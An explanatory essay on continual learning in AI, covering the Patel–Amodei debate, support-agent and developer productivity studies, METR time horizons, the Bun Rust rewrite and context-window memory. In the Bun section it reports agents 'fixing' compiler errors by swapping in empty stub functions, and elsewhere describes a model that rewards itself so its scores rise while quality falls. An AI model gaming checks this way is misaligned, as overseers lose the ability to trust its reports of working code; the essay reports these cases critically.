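The big-world argument supports the claim that a worker needs to keep adjusting, but it doesn't establish how often the weights have to change. If an editor's audience changes slowly and the developer releases a better model every few months, notes about the audience might be enough between releases. Sutton rejects this solution and says that a system whose weights never change does not learn while it runs. That is a claim about what counts as learning, and Patel could be satisfied with an editor that doesn't meet Sutton's definition.

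### Sorting what the editor learns

Patel told Amodei that his editors learn the audience's preferences, his own tastes and the trade-offs between them. But he also said that what a new employee learns in the first months is hard to define. Dividing this learning into four kinds makes the dispute easier to work through. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| What the editor learns | Example | Could pretraining supply it? | Could a long briefing supply it? | What still needs practice |
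|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | A sponsor's name must appear in the first minute | No, because they are private or new | Yes, if someone keeps it up to date | Very little |
| Preferences | Patel likes to keep a digression if the guest is enjoying it | Only the general conventions of editing | Partly, through rules and many past examples | Fine distinctions that he recognizes but cannot state |
| Procedures | Send the guest a draft before making the short clips | Only common ways of working | Mostly | Exceptions, and finding a better procedure |
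| Practised skill | Sensing that a cut comes slightly too early | Much of the general skill, perhaps with RL | Very little | Whatever is peculiar to this programme |

An AI editor can already learn from pretraining how interviews usually work, and it could learn to make clean cuts by practising on other people's footage. A briefing can supply nearly all the facts and most of the procedures. That leaves preferences that Patel cannot put into words, and skills so specific to his programme that practice elsewhere doesn't develop them. There are few of these, but they could account for most of the difference between an adequate editor and one he would want to keep.

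These categories also overlap, which makes an editor's work harder to hand over. "Cut the boring parts" is a preference that is easy to state, but carrying it out requires skill at judging what will bore these particular viewers, so an editor could follow every written rule and still cut the wrong parts.

### Learning the job from its records

Amodei replied to Patel that an AI editor could work much of this out before its first edit. Once it could use a computer reliably, it would watch earlier interviews, study the history of edits and read what viewers had written online. It would also ask Patel and his staff questions.

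Comparing a raw recording with the published version shows every passage the editor kept or removed, so an archive of a hundred episodes would contain thousands of decisions that nobody wrote down as rules. A model could infer from them that Patel tolerates long technical explanations but cuts repeated questions. This weakens the premise that undocumented knowledge is unavailable to a newcomer, because finished work contains evidence of the judgments behind it.

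But the archive usually does not contain the reasons for the cuts. An editor may have removed one passage because it was dull and another because the guest asked her to, and both cuts would look the same in the archive. The model could ask about confusing cuts, and Patel could probably answer many questions he would never have thought to cover in a briefing. He would have more trouble explaining why one cut feels right and another does not.

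Old edits also contain corrections of other people's mistakes. One reader of Patel's December essay observed that people learning calculus tend to misunderstand it in the same few ways, so a teacher can warn them in advance, whereas AI's mistakes are hard to predict. If an AI editor has a habit that no human editor had, such as cutting every pause a guest takes to think, the old edits will contain no correction of it. Someone will have to notice the habit after the AI starts work and find a way to make the correction last.

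Patel immediately replied to Amodei that better computer use would not be enough. Finding clips in a transcript requires no mouse or screen, and models were perhaps a seven out of ten at it, but he still hired people because he could not help the models improve.

One of Patel's examples supports his opponents' view, though. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote one completely and showed it the result. The model's next suggestions were good. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel complained that the model lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Mowshowitz proposed collecting such rewrites and putting them in the context window at the start of every session. If one corrected paragraph can teach the model something about Patel's style, a set of well-chosen corrections may teach it more, without any change to its weights.

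This answer works best for preferences that appear in a short piece of text. In video, one decision can depend on an hour of conversation, and it may take months to discover that viewers dislike a certain kind of opening. The answer also leaves Patel to choose the examples, whereas a good human editor decides for herself which of his remarks are worth remembering.

### Retraining a model for one employer

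Greenblatt thinks Patel gave up on training too early. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he guessed that simple fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) with a little RL would solve the podcasting tasks Patel had described. An AI system might run the process itself. He said companies just had not offered this as an easy feature. The start-up Trajectory now sells something like it.

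Patel had considered a similar idea, in which a model might take a general comment from him, invent practice problems with checkable answers and train on them until it had corrected the weakness. He thought this sounded very hard and doubted it would work for many kinds of task and feedback.

Greenblatt replied that RL doesn't have to take that form. His best guess is that people learn at work mostly by noticing, from a colleague's reaction or the result itself, that something went well or badly, and then changing what they do. An AI could use RL in the same way. He says current models learn less from each attempt than people do and are worse at reliably judging their own work. Unreliable judgment becomes a more serious problem when a model trains on its own judgments. If an AI editor overrates fast cutting, for example, it will reward itself for faster and faster cuts, and its edits will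 get worse while its scores rise. Greenblatt considers both disadvantages matters of degree and thinks models are improving in both areas.

The differences of degree are large at present. An editor who completes one episode a week finishes only 26 in six months, while Cheng and colleagues used 8,192 attempts in a single training step of their experiments. The gap narrows if Patel comments on individual cuts, since 200 judgments per episode would add up to 5,200 in six months. But he would have to look at every one of those cuts, which defeats part of the purpose of employing an editor.

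*Prosaic Continual Learning* raises the same difficulty about fine-tuning. Records of a day's or even a month's work are very little data to train a model on. According to the essay, such training cannot reliably teach new things, though it may bring out knowledge the model already has. That could be enough for some of Patel's tasks. A model that has read many edited interviews may already be able to tidy a transcript in many styles, so fine-tuning only has to make it choose his. Learning to recognize something new about his audience would require much more.

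Another reply to Patel is that developers can specialize models in layers. A legal-AI company could fine-tune a general model for law, then produce versions for different countries. A large firm could adapt its country's version to its own practice, and perhaps train it further for each department or role. Anything the model still lacked would be supplied in its context window. On this argument, companies do little of this now because general models improve so quickly that a specialized one soon falls behind. If progress slowed, a specialized model would stay competitive for longer.

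The cost of a narrow layer is hard to recover, as it is for a narrow RL environment. Thousands of firms could share a model for contract law, but a model of one partner's drafting habits has only one user. Supporters of the layered approach concede that a podcaster with a few editors is in the same position as that partner. They expect someone to build a general podcast editor that is good enough for most programmes, even if it wouldn't satisfy Patel. It could take a great deal of work away from human editors, but Patel's question of whether an AI would be as good as the editor he has would remain open.

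### Is learning the main obstacle?

A model can fail at a job for reasons unrelated to learning. In a 2025 reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt said he thought this was true of most useful tasks. Agents at the time could not match people given three hours for a software engineering task. People do learn in three hours, but they don't gain months of experience, so Greenblatt thought the agents failed mostly because they were bad at acting as agents or were generally confused. He accepted that learning could well be the main obstacle in Patel's podcasting tasks.

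This argument depends on which obstacle comes first. A model that cannot do three hours of work reliably will gain little from remembering last month's work. As models get better at longer tasks, the failures Greenblatt describes should matter less, and lack of experience could then matter more. This is consistent with his agreement with much of Patel's essay, including Patel's doubt that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

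Lambert objects to using people as the standard. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares AI developers' present task to turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a modern airliner, where copying birds would not help. He thinks language models will not learn continually the way people do, but systems built around them will still learn continually. Models already pick up subtle context very quickly, and he expected the stronger models of the next 18 months to make features such as ChatGPT's memory begin to seem magical.

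Better context would help most with the information that Patel's editors have gathered, and least with their practised skill. Lambert also says that AI need not be a drop-in replacement for human workers, and that augmenting their work may be a better aim. This reasonably defends the revenue claim, but the remote-worker claim requires AI to replace workers. Patel later said that GPT-6 still could not be his video editor, which suggests that better models had not yet solved the problem for him, although one employer's opinion is weak evidence about other employers.

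Mowshowitz questions whether the comparison with employees is fair. He argues that people often take years to become profitable for their employers, and that some firms hire for what they will need in year four. American doctors spend four years in medical school after college, then several more in a residency that requires subsidy. A podcaster's hundred hours of work on AI tools is little by comparison. He thinks methods such as memory features and occasional fine-tuning could already teach models the kind of preferences Patel complains they don't learn, if somebody worked on it properly.

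He may well be right about preferences. But an employer pays a new editor while she learns and does not have to design how she learns. Some of the hundred hours spent on the model went into working out how to teach it.

### What experience does for a support agent

Patel told Amodei that employers commonly describe a new employee as not very useful for the first few months and very valuable later. How much this matters economically depends on how steeply employees improve and how long they stay.

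Suppose a new employee starts at half of full output and improves steadily to full output over six months, while a fixed model produces 70% of full output from the first day. The employee is working faster than the model after about two and a half months, and has produced more in total by the end of the fifth month. If the employee stays ten years, the model's early lead is negligible. A model that costs much less might still be the better buy if the employer can use work of that standard.

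Pay is a poor measure of such improvement. It can rise with tenure because a firm rewards people for staying, or because weaker workers leave, raising the average pay of those who remain. Direct measures of output are better. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used them to study 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong, so the job required knowledge of the product as well as patience with annoyed customers.

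New customer support agents need a lot of training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of agents leave each year, that replacing each one costs $10,000 to $20,000, and that the average supervisor spends at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker performers. If agents left at a steady rate, half of any group would be gone within about nine months. An employer would get only a few months of fully experienced work from a typical recruit, so a model that never improved would be at less of a disadvantage than in a job that people keep for years.

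The company introduced an AI assistant, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. It was a version of OpenAI's GPT, fine-tuned on past conversations labeled with their results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The developer also marked which conversations came from top performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant internal documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. When the assistant had too little training data for a situation, it suggested nothing.

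Agents did not all get the assistant at once, because only two people were available to give the introductory training and the company had limited the number of licences. Managers also staggered the sessions so that a whole team would not be absent together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in an agent's results after getting the assistant with changes among agents who did not yet have it. Their equation was

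*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* × *AI*ᵢₜ + *γ* × *X*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *y*ᵢₜ is the number of problems agent *i* solved per hour in month *t*. The term *α*ᵢ allows for lasting differences between agents, and *δ*ₜ for months that were busy or slow for everyone. *AI*ᵢₜ is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, *X*ᵢₜ records how long the agent has been in the job, and *ε*ᵢₜ is whatever the other terms do not explain. The effect of the assistant is *β*.

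Agents solved 2.0 problems an hour before they received the assistant and 2.5 afterwards, a rise of 25%. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for growing experience and other factors, the average effect was 15%. It was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, and close to zero for the most skilled and experienced. The best agents' conversations became slightly worse.

Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. By that measure, the assistant made up for at least four months on the job. But the comparison is between different people, and with such high turnover, some of those who were bad at the job from the start may have left before six months, so part of the experienced agents' advantage may not come from learning.

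Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at periods when the assistant stopped working. Agents who had been using it still solved problems faster than they had before they got access, so they had evidently learned something from it. The improvement was larger among those who had used it longer, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. This is some evidence against the premise that written advice can't convey practised skill, although the agents were practising with real customers while they received the advice.

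### Experience without learning on the job

The support assistant's developer trained it on the experience of many agents, so it could offer the relevant part to a new recruit without having spent months on the job itself. A company can therefore pass on some of what experienced workers know, including habits they may be unable to describe, without a model that updates its weights during use. Later recruits may have used newer versions of the software, but the gains were similar whether agents got access early or late.

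Pooling experience helps particularly with unusual problems. The 3 million chats in the study come to about 580 per agent. If a problem comes up once in every 5,000 chats, an agent with that much experience has only an 11% chance of having seen it, while the 3 million chats will contain about 600 examples. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported the largest gains for moderately rare problems, which individual agents seldom meet but for which the system has enough data.

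A problem that arises once in a million chats would appear three times, and a problem caused by yesterday's software update would not appear at all. The company still relied on people for new problems. Managers met each agent once a week, and might explain how to get around a recent bug or what a change in tax law meant for customers. Agents remained responsible for every message. The 15% therefore measures how much a tool improved the work of human agents, and is little evidence of how well the same model would have done the job alone.

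Editing Patel's podcast produces much less shared experience than customer support does. Thousands of support agents do nearly the same work, each chat lasts less than an hour, and the company records whether the agent solved the problem. A podcast might publish 50 episodes a year, and when one gets fewer viewers than usual, the cause may be the editing or the guest. Pooling records from many podcasts would teach an AI how to edit podcasts in general, but much less about what Patel wants from his.

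Even in customer support, someone has to gain experience before a model can pass it on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents followed the AI assistant's suggestions more closely over time, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. They warn that if the best agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the assistant may be less able to handle new problems. A company that replaced all its human agents would have to get those solutions from the AI's own conversations. It could still see from its records which customers got help, but the AI would have to try something new before a later version could learn from it.

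## Software engineering: a job whose knowledge is written down

Software engineers leave a much fuller record of their work than podcast editors or support agents do, because everything a program needs to run has to be written down. If a model with fixed weights can do any skilled job from start to finish, it should be able to do software engineering.

### What a codebase records

A codebase is the full text of a company's programs, and it shows how the product works today. Version-control software also keeps every earlier version, with the name of the person who made each change and usually a short message about the reason. Developers propose a change as a pull request, colleagues comment on it, and someone merges it into the main version. The comments stay on file, so a newcomer who wonders why a function rounds prices down can often find the change that introduced the rounding and the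 discussion about it.

Tests also record knowledge, and unlike notes, they catch mistakes by developers who haven't read them. If an online shop once crashed on an order from a customer with no surname, the developer who fixes the fault can add a small program that places such an order and checks that it goes through. If someone who has never heard of the crash reintroduces the fault years later, the test will fail within minutes. Podcast editing has nothing similar, since no program fails when an editor cuts a pause that Patel would have kept.

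Amodei used coding to argue that on-the-job learning matters less than Patel thinks. He told Patel that the model's lack of a year's experience at a company was "not high up on the list of complaints" he saw about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves. Patel replied that the codebase acts as an external memory. He thought AI had progressed quickly at coding because of this advantage, and he did not know how many other jobs had it. Amodei answered that Patel was conceding the point for coding. If a model can read in one session what takes a new employee six months to learn, reading it into the context window replaces on-the-job learning.

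These positions are compatible because how much a worker needs to learn on the job depends partly on how much earlier workers wrote down. Few workers write down as much as programmers do, and programmers produce most of their records in the course of their work. Employers in other fields could keep better records, but they would have to pay for it.

Amodei's description is also slightly too simple, because a large codebase does not fit in a context window. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with about 6.5 million lines of code. At ten tokens a line, that is 65 million tokens, more than thirty times the largest windows in common use. An agent therefore searches for files that seem relevant and reads those. It can miss a file that it had no reason to search for but that an experienced colleague would have known about.

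Some knowledge never reaches the repository. Developers rarely record the designs they briefly considered and rejected, or which customer would complain most about a small change to the interface.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, summarizes progress with a measure called the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs:

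*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the person's time, *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR measured *h* at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). For Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated a month later, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which predates a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

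An agent with a 12-hour horizon is far from dependable on 12-hour tasks. If *β* is 1 (an illustrative value), the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take about seven minutes. An employer who cannot easily spot failures will care more about the length of task the agent can complete 99% of the time than about its 12-hour horizon.

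Developers have nonetheless let AI write much of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own count. Patel pointed out to Amodei that compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, have long written all of the code that computers actually run. Amodei accepted this and described further steps: models write all the code, then do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up systems and writing memos, and then do all of today's tasks. He said that even then engineers might move to higher-level work, and that a 90% fall in demand for them would be a further step.

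### What familiarity is worth

METR's horizons depend on which people the agent is compared with. METR usually times skilled people who are new to the particular task, as an outside contractor would be. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared contractors with a repository's regular maintainers on the same issues (recorded bugs and requests), and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

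At this ratio, a maintainer would finish a task at the 12-hour horizon in 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. An agent that can do such tasks is still useful, but an employer comparing it with an established member of staff would find it much less impressive than the 12-hour figure suggests. The conversion is rough because METR compared only a few issues, and the contractors may have differed from the maintainers in skill as well as familiarity with the code.

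Contractors can read the whole repository, so some of the knowledge they lack is available to them, but finding and absorbing it takes time. A model reads far faster. If most of the maintainers' advantage comes from having already read the code, an agent can make up most of it in minutes, as Amodei claims. Faster reading won't help with things the maintainers never wrote down. Kwa and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the maintainers' advantage. An experiment could test this by giving the contractors a week to study the code before timing them.

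### Half a million lines in eleven days

A 2026 project shows how much an agent can do when nearly all the knowledge it needs is written down. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and crashes and memory leaks had become a persistent problem. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The work took 11 days, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

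Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table that every later agent could read. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others reviewed the change in separate context windows, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

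None of the translated code worked at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Bun's tests, which make over a million checks, are written in TypeScript and run the finished program from outside, so the same tests could be used for both the Zig and Rust versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on every platform.

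Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 old bugs and introduced 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since repaired. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who already knew the codebase would have needed a year. Most of this is Sumner's account, though the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence that his copy of Claude Code was already running on an unreleased version of Bun, as Sumner had said.

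The agents' weights did not change during those 11 days, but the project as a whole learned on the job, with the lessons stored in notes. When Claude "fixed" compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner added a rule to the reviewers' instructions, and within hours the agents stopped doing it. When agents working in the same folder began undoing one another's changes, he had Claude forbid the commands responsible. His principle was to correct the process that produced bad code and leave the code itself to the agents. However, Sumner, who had five years' experience of Bun, usually decided what the lessons were.

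Translating a program is also an unusually favourable task, because the old program specified in full detail what the new one had to do and nobody had to find out what users wanted. Sumner says the company would never have paid for the rewrite and would have gone on fixing bugs one at a time, so his estimate of three engineer-years does not mean that Claude replaced three engineers.

### Are developers faster?

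In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test how AI affects ordinary work. As Willison summarized it, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, typically an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they felt more productive.

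The AI's lack of familiarity with the code probably explains part of this. If an outsider takes 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer, a task that took these developers an hour or two would take an outsider 5 to 36 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of that spring, had a horizon of about one hour on METR's scale. So the developers, who knew their projects very well, were getting help from something like a fast but unreliable contractor. METR's list of likely causes included the developers' familiarity with the code, the unwritten knowledge it required, unreliable AI output and the size of the projects.

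Newer models seem to have removed at least some of the disadvantage. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, the returning developers now took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its figures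 suggest, but it can't say by how much.

The change between the trials counts against the view that missing on-the-job learning was the main obstacle, because the later tools still ran on models with fixed weights. Developers now had better models, and agents that could do more of a task without supervision. Many developers were reluctant to give these up, but this is only weak evidence of a large speed-up, because the original participants also felt faster when they were slower. Their reluctance does suggest that developers no longer saw the models' unfamiliarity with their projects as a reason to do the work themselves.

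### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues followed a single firm for much longer. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within 12 months. The company paid for unlimited use of coding agents. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, and logs of who used AI and how much.

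Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues made the same kind of before-and-after comparison as the study of support agents. They separated an immediate jump from later growth with the equation

log *y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *β*₁ × *Adopted*ᵢₜ + *β*₂ × log(1 + *L*ᵢₜ) + *θ* × *Post*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

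in which *y*ᵢₜ is developer *i*'s pull requests in month *t*, *Adopted*ᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer used AI, *L*ᵢₜ is the number of lines AI had written for that developer up to the previous month, and *Post*ₜ is 1 after the order to double output. The term *α*ᵢ again allows for lasting differences between people.

He and colleagues prefer a version that replaces *Post*ₜ with a separate term for every calendar month. In that version, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the total gain at April 2026 levels of use was 46%. The rest of the gain came with accumulated use, as each doubling of *L* was associated with about 1.7% more pull requests. Two other methods, which compare developers only with those who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect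 that grows over time.

The finding most relevant to continual learning is that developers got more out of the agents the longer they used them, even though the agents' weights did not change in response to the company's work. The developers may have learned which tasks to delegate and how to describe them, in which case the people did the on-the-job learning. That would raise output but make it harder to replace developers with agents, since the company would lose much of the gain if it dismissed the people who had learned. Better models may also account for some of the growth. Anthropic released three during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate their effects from the general increase in use. When they tested a fake release date as a check, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

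Adopting AI raised output by 44% in the company's repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody still at the company remembers, so agents may have helped less there because they lacked this unwritten knowledge. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may suit the models better, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

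### The queue for review

The clearest limit on the company's output was people's time. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded mostly by giving the work to software:

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
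|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Pull requests that the company attributed to AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developers in the same month. The number of correction rounds stayed level, so it does not explain the delay. This pattern may differ elsewhere. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

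A lack of on-the-job learning cannot be the main reason for this queue. The company had people review 89% of pull requests even when people wrote nearly all of them, so code from an AI with ten years' experience of the codebase would have waited in the same queue. Review slows the company down because the company produces code faster than people can read it.

A code review is more useful when whoever wrote the code learns from it. When a senior engineer tells a junior colleague that the billing service must never retry a failed payment, the colleague remembers it next time. An agent will not remember it unless someone adds the rule to its instructions or writes a test for it. Reviewers now approved half of the company's pull requests without comment, which left nothing for a person or an agent to learn from.

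Human review has declined less uniformly in AI developers' own public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, but the difference vanished after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

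He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one stayed low, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to change each year. Developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 and a larger share were features and bug fixes. But He and colleagues could not tell how much this work was worth to customers, and they regard the results from this well-funded, enthusiastic company as closer to an upper limit than an average.

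### More code than software

Early in 2026 Patel asked Amodei why he could see no renaissance of new software if agents were so productive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang have since found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

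If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity could have gone into better software, and some into projects that nobody finished. A release also requires steps that coding agents may not speed up, such as deciding what to include and getting other people's approval. A worker who learned on the job would face many of the same delays.

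The flat downloads are harder to interpret. Users have limited time and may not want more software, however good it is. In that case demand is the constraint, and better AI would not remove it quickly. Or the extra releases may not have been what users wanted. People learn what users want over years in a job, and a codebase records this poorly because it contains the features a company built but seldom those it should have built instead. So too little on-the-job learning could still be limiting the value of new software, even where it does not limit the writing of code.

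### Agents that inherit their own code

Most coding tests end when the agent's program works, but at a company somebody then has to extend that program, often for years. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) built *SlopCodeBench* to test whether agents can extend their own code. It has 36 problems of three to eight stages each, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages require the tool to handle other programming languages, match patterns in a program's structure and repair the code it finds. An agent that starts by writing special rules for Python throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it later.

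At each stage the agent gets the new requirements and its earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. It never sees the tests. GPT 5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. It passed all the tests for the new stage at 28.1% of stages, and the tests of explicitly requested core functions at 66.8%. No model finished a whole problem without an error. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores are probably out of date, but the way the code deteriorated is still informative.

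Orlanski and colleagues measured how far each program's complexity had piled up in a few overgrown functions. They gave each function a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity counts the separate paths through the function, so each extra decision adds one. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, a program with one 100-line function of complexity 20 and ten 16-line functions of complexity 3 has masses of 200 and 10 × 12, so its erosion is 200/320, or 63%.

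Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages by copying nearly identical code for each new option. The agents' programs averaged 68% erosion, compared with 34% for 473 open-source repositories written largely by people. Erosion increased in only 53% of those repositories. The comparison is imperfect because one stage of the benchmark may involve far more change than one saved revision of a mature project, and nobody gave the 36 problems to human programmers.

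Instructions improved the quality of the code at the start, but most models' code still got worse at each stage about as quickly as it did without them. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the average erosion of its code fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages it passed completely also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

An agent that starts each stage afresh cannot learn from living with a bad design, as a developer probably would. But the bad designs may instead come from how the models were trained. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks typically rewards a program that passes its current tests, and adding a branch to an existing function is often the quickest way to pass. A model trained on sequences of changes, with reward for the later ones, might design better from the beginning even if its weights stayed fixed in use. Orlanski and colleagues also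 withheld the record that makes coding so favourable to agents. Sumner's agents could use over a million checks to detect when they had broken something, while the agents in *SlopCodeBench* had only the examples in the requirements and whatever tests they thought to write.

### Decisions whose reasons disappear

An agent can lose the reasons for its decisions even within one project. When a long session fills the context window, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Patel complained in his 2025 essay that Claude Code would often undo a speed optimization they had worked hard to find, because the summary left out why they had made the change. The faster code was still in the repository, but without the explanation it looked needlessly complicated to the agent.

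Programmers had this problem long before AI, and they handle it by writing a comment beside the odd-looking code or a test that fails if the program slows down. An agent can do both if it recognizes at the time that a later reader will need the explanation. But a comment may not be enough. During the translation of Bun, an agent set the size of a block of memory to 64 where the original had used 2,048, and left a comment that the number was temporary and should be replaced in a later phase. That phase ended with the number unchanged. This cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some users' projects exceeded it. The agent had written down what remained to be done, but every test passed, so no other agent had a failure to investigate that would have led it to the comment.

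## Storing six months of experience in the context window, in notes or in the weights

Most employers write down far less than a software company does, so a model working for them would have to build up its own record of the job. Suppose a woman starts work in the accounts office of a wholesaler. On an ordinary day she spends two hours in conversation, which at normal speaking speed comes to about 24,000 tokens. She reads for an hour and a half, or about 30,000 tokens, and writes another 6,000. Six months is about 130 working days, so her experience comes to

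60,000 × 130 = 7.8 million tokens

The daily figure is an assumption, and a lawyer might take in twice as much. At the assumed rate, the context windows of one to two million tokens that several companies offer would hold her first three to seven weeks of experience.

The count leaves out nearly everything she sees. At a million tokens an hour, a video of her screen would take 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, more than all the text from the six months. The count also leaves out the skill she gains from practice. After matching ten thousand invoices to orders, she can spot a wrong one almost at a glance, but a transcript would contain only the invoices and what she did with them.

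### The memory a long window needs

A language model consists of a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the model compares it with the keys of the earlier ones, and the results determine how much of each earlier value it mixes in. The software saves the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store is the key-value cache. Each layer makes the comparison several times in parallel, in units called heads, and several heads may share one set of keys and values. Every token therefore adds

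2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

to the cache. The head dimension is the length of one key or value, and the 2 is there because the cache holds both.

Llama 3 70B, an openly available Meta model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and it stores each number in two bytes. The formula therefore gives 327,680 bytes per token, the 320 kilobytes cited on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The clerk's 7.8 million tokens would need 2.56 terabytes, about 18 times as much memory as the model's own weights. That would fill 32 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, for one clerk. The number of comparisons grows even faster than the memory, because the model compares each token with every token before it. Making a window 7.8 times as long requires about 61 times as many comparisons.

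The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a much smaller cache in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its models merge the entries of neighbouring tokens into a weighted average. In the simpler of its two versions,

merged entry = *s*₁*C*₁ + *s*₂*C*₂ + … + *s*ₘ*C*ₘ

where *C*₁ to *C*ₘ are the entries of *m* neighbouring tokens. The shares *s* add up to 1, and the model learns in training how to set them. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and then use only the merged entries that score as most relevant to the current token. Other layers merge many more tokens and use all the results. The most recent tokens also remain available unmerged.

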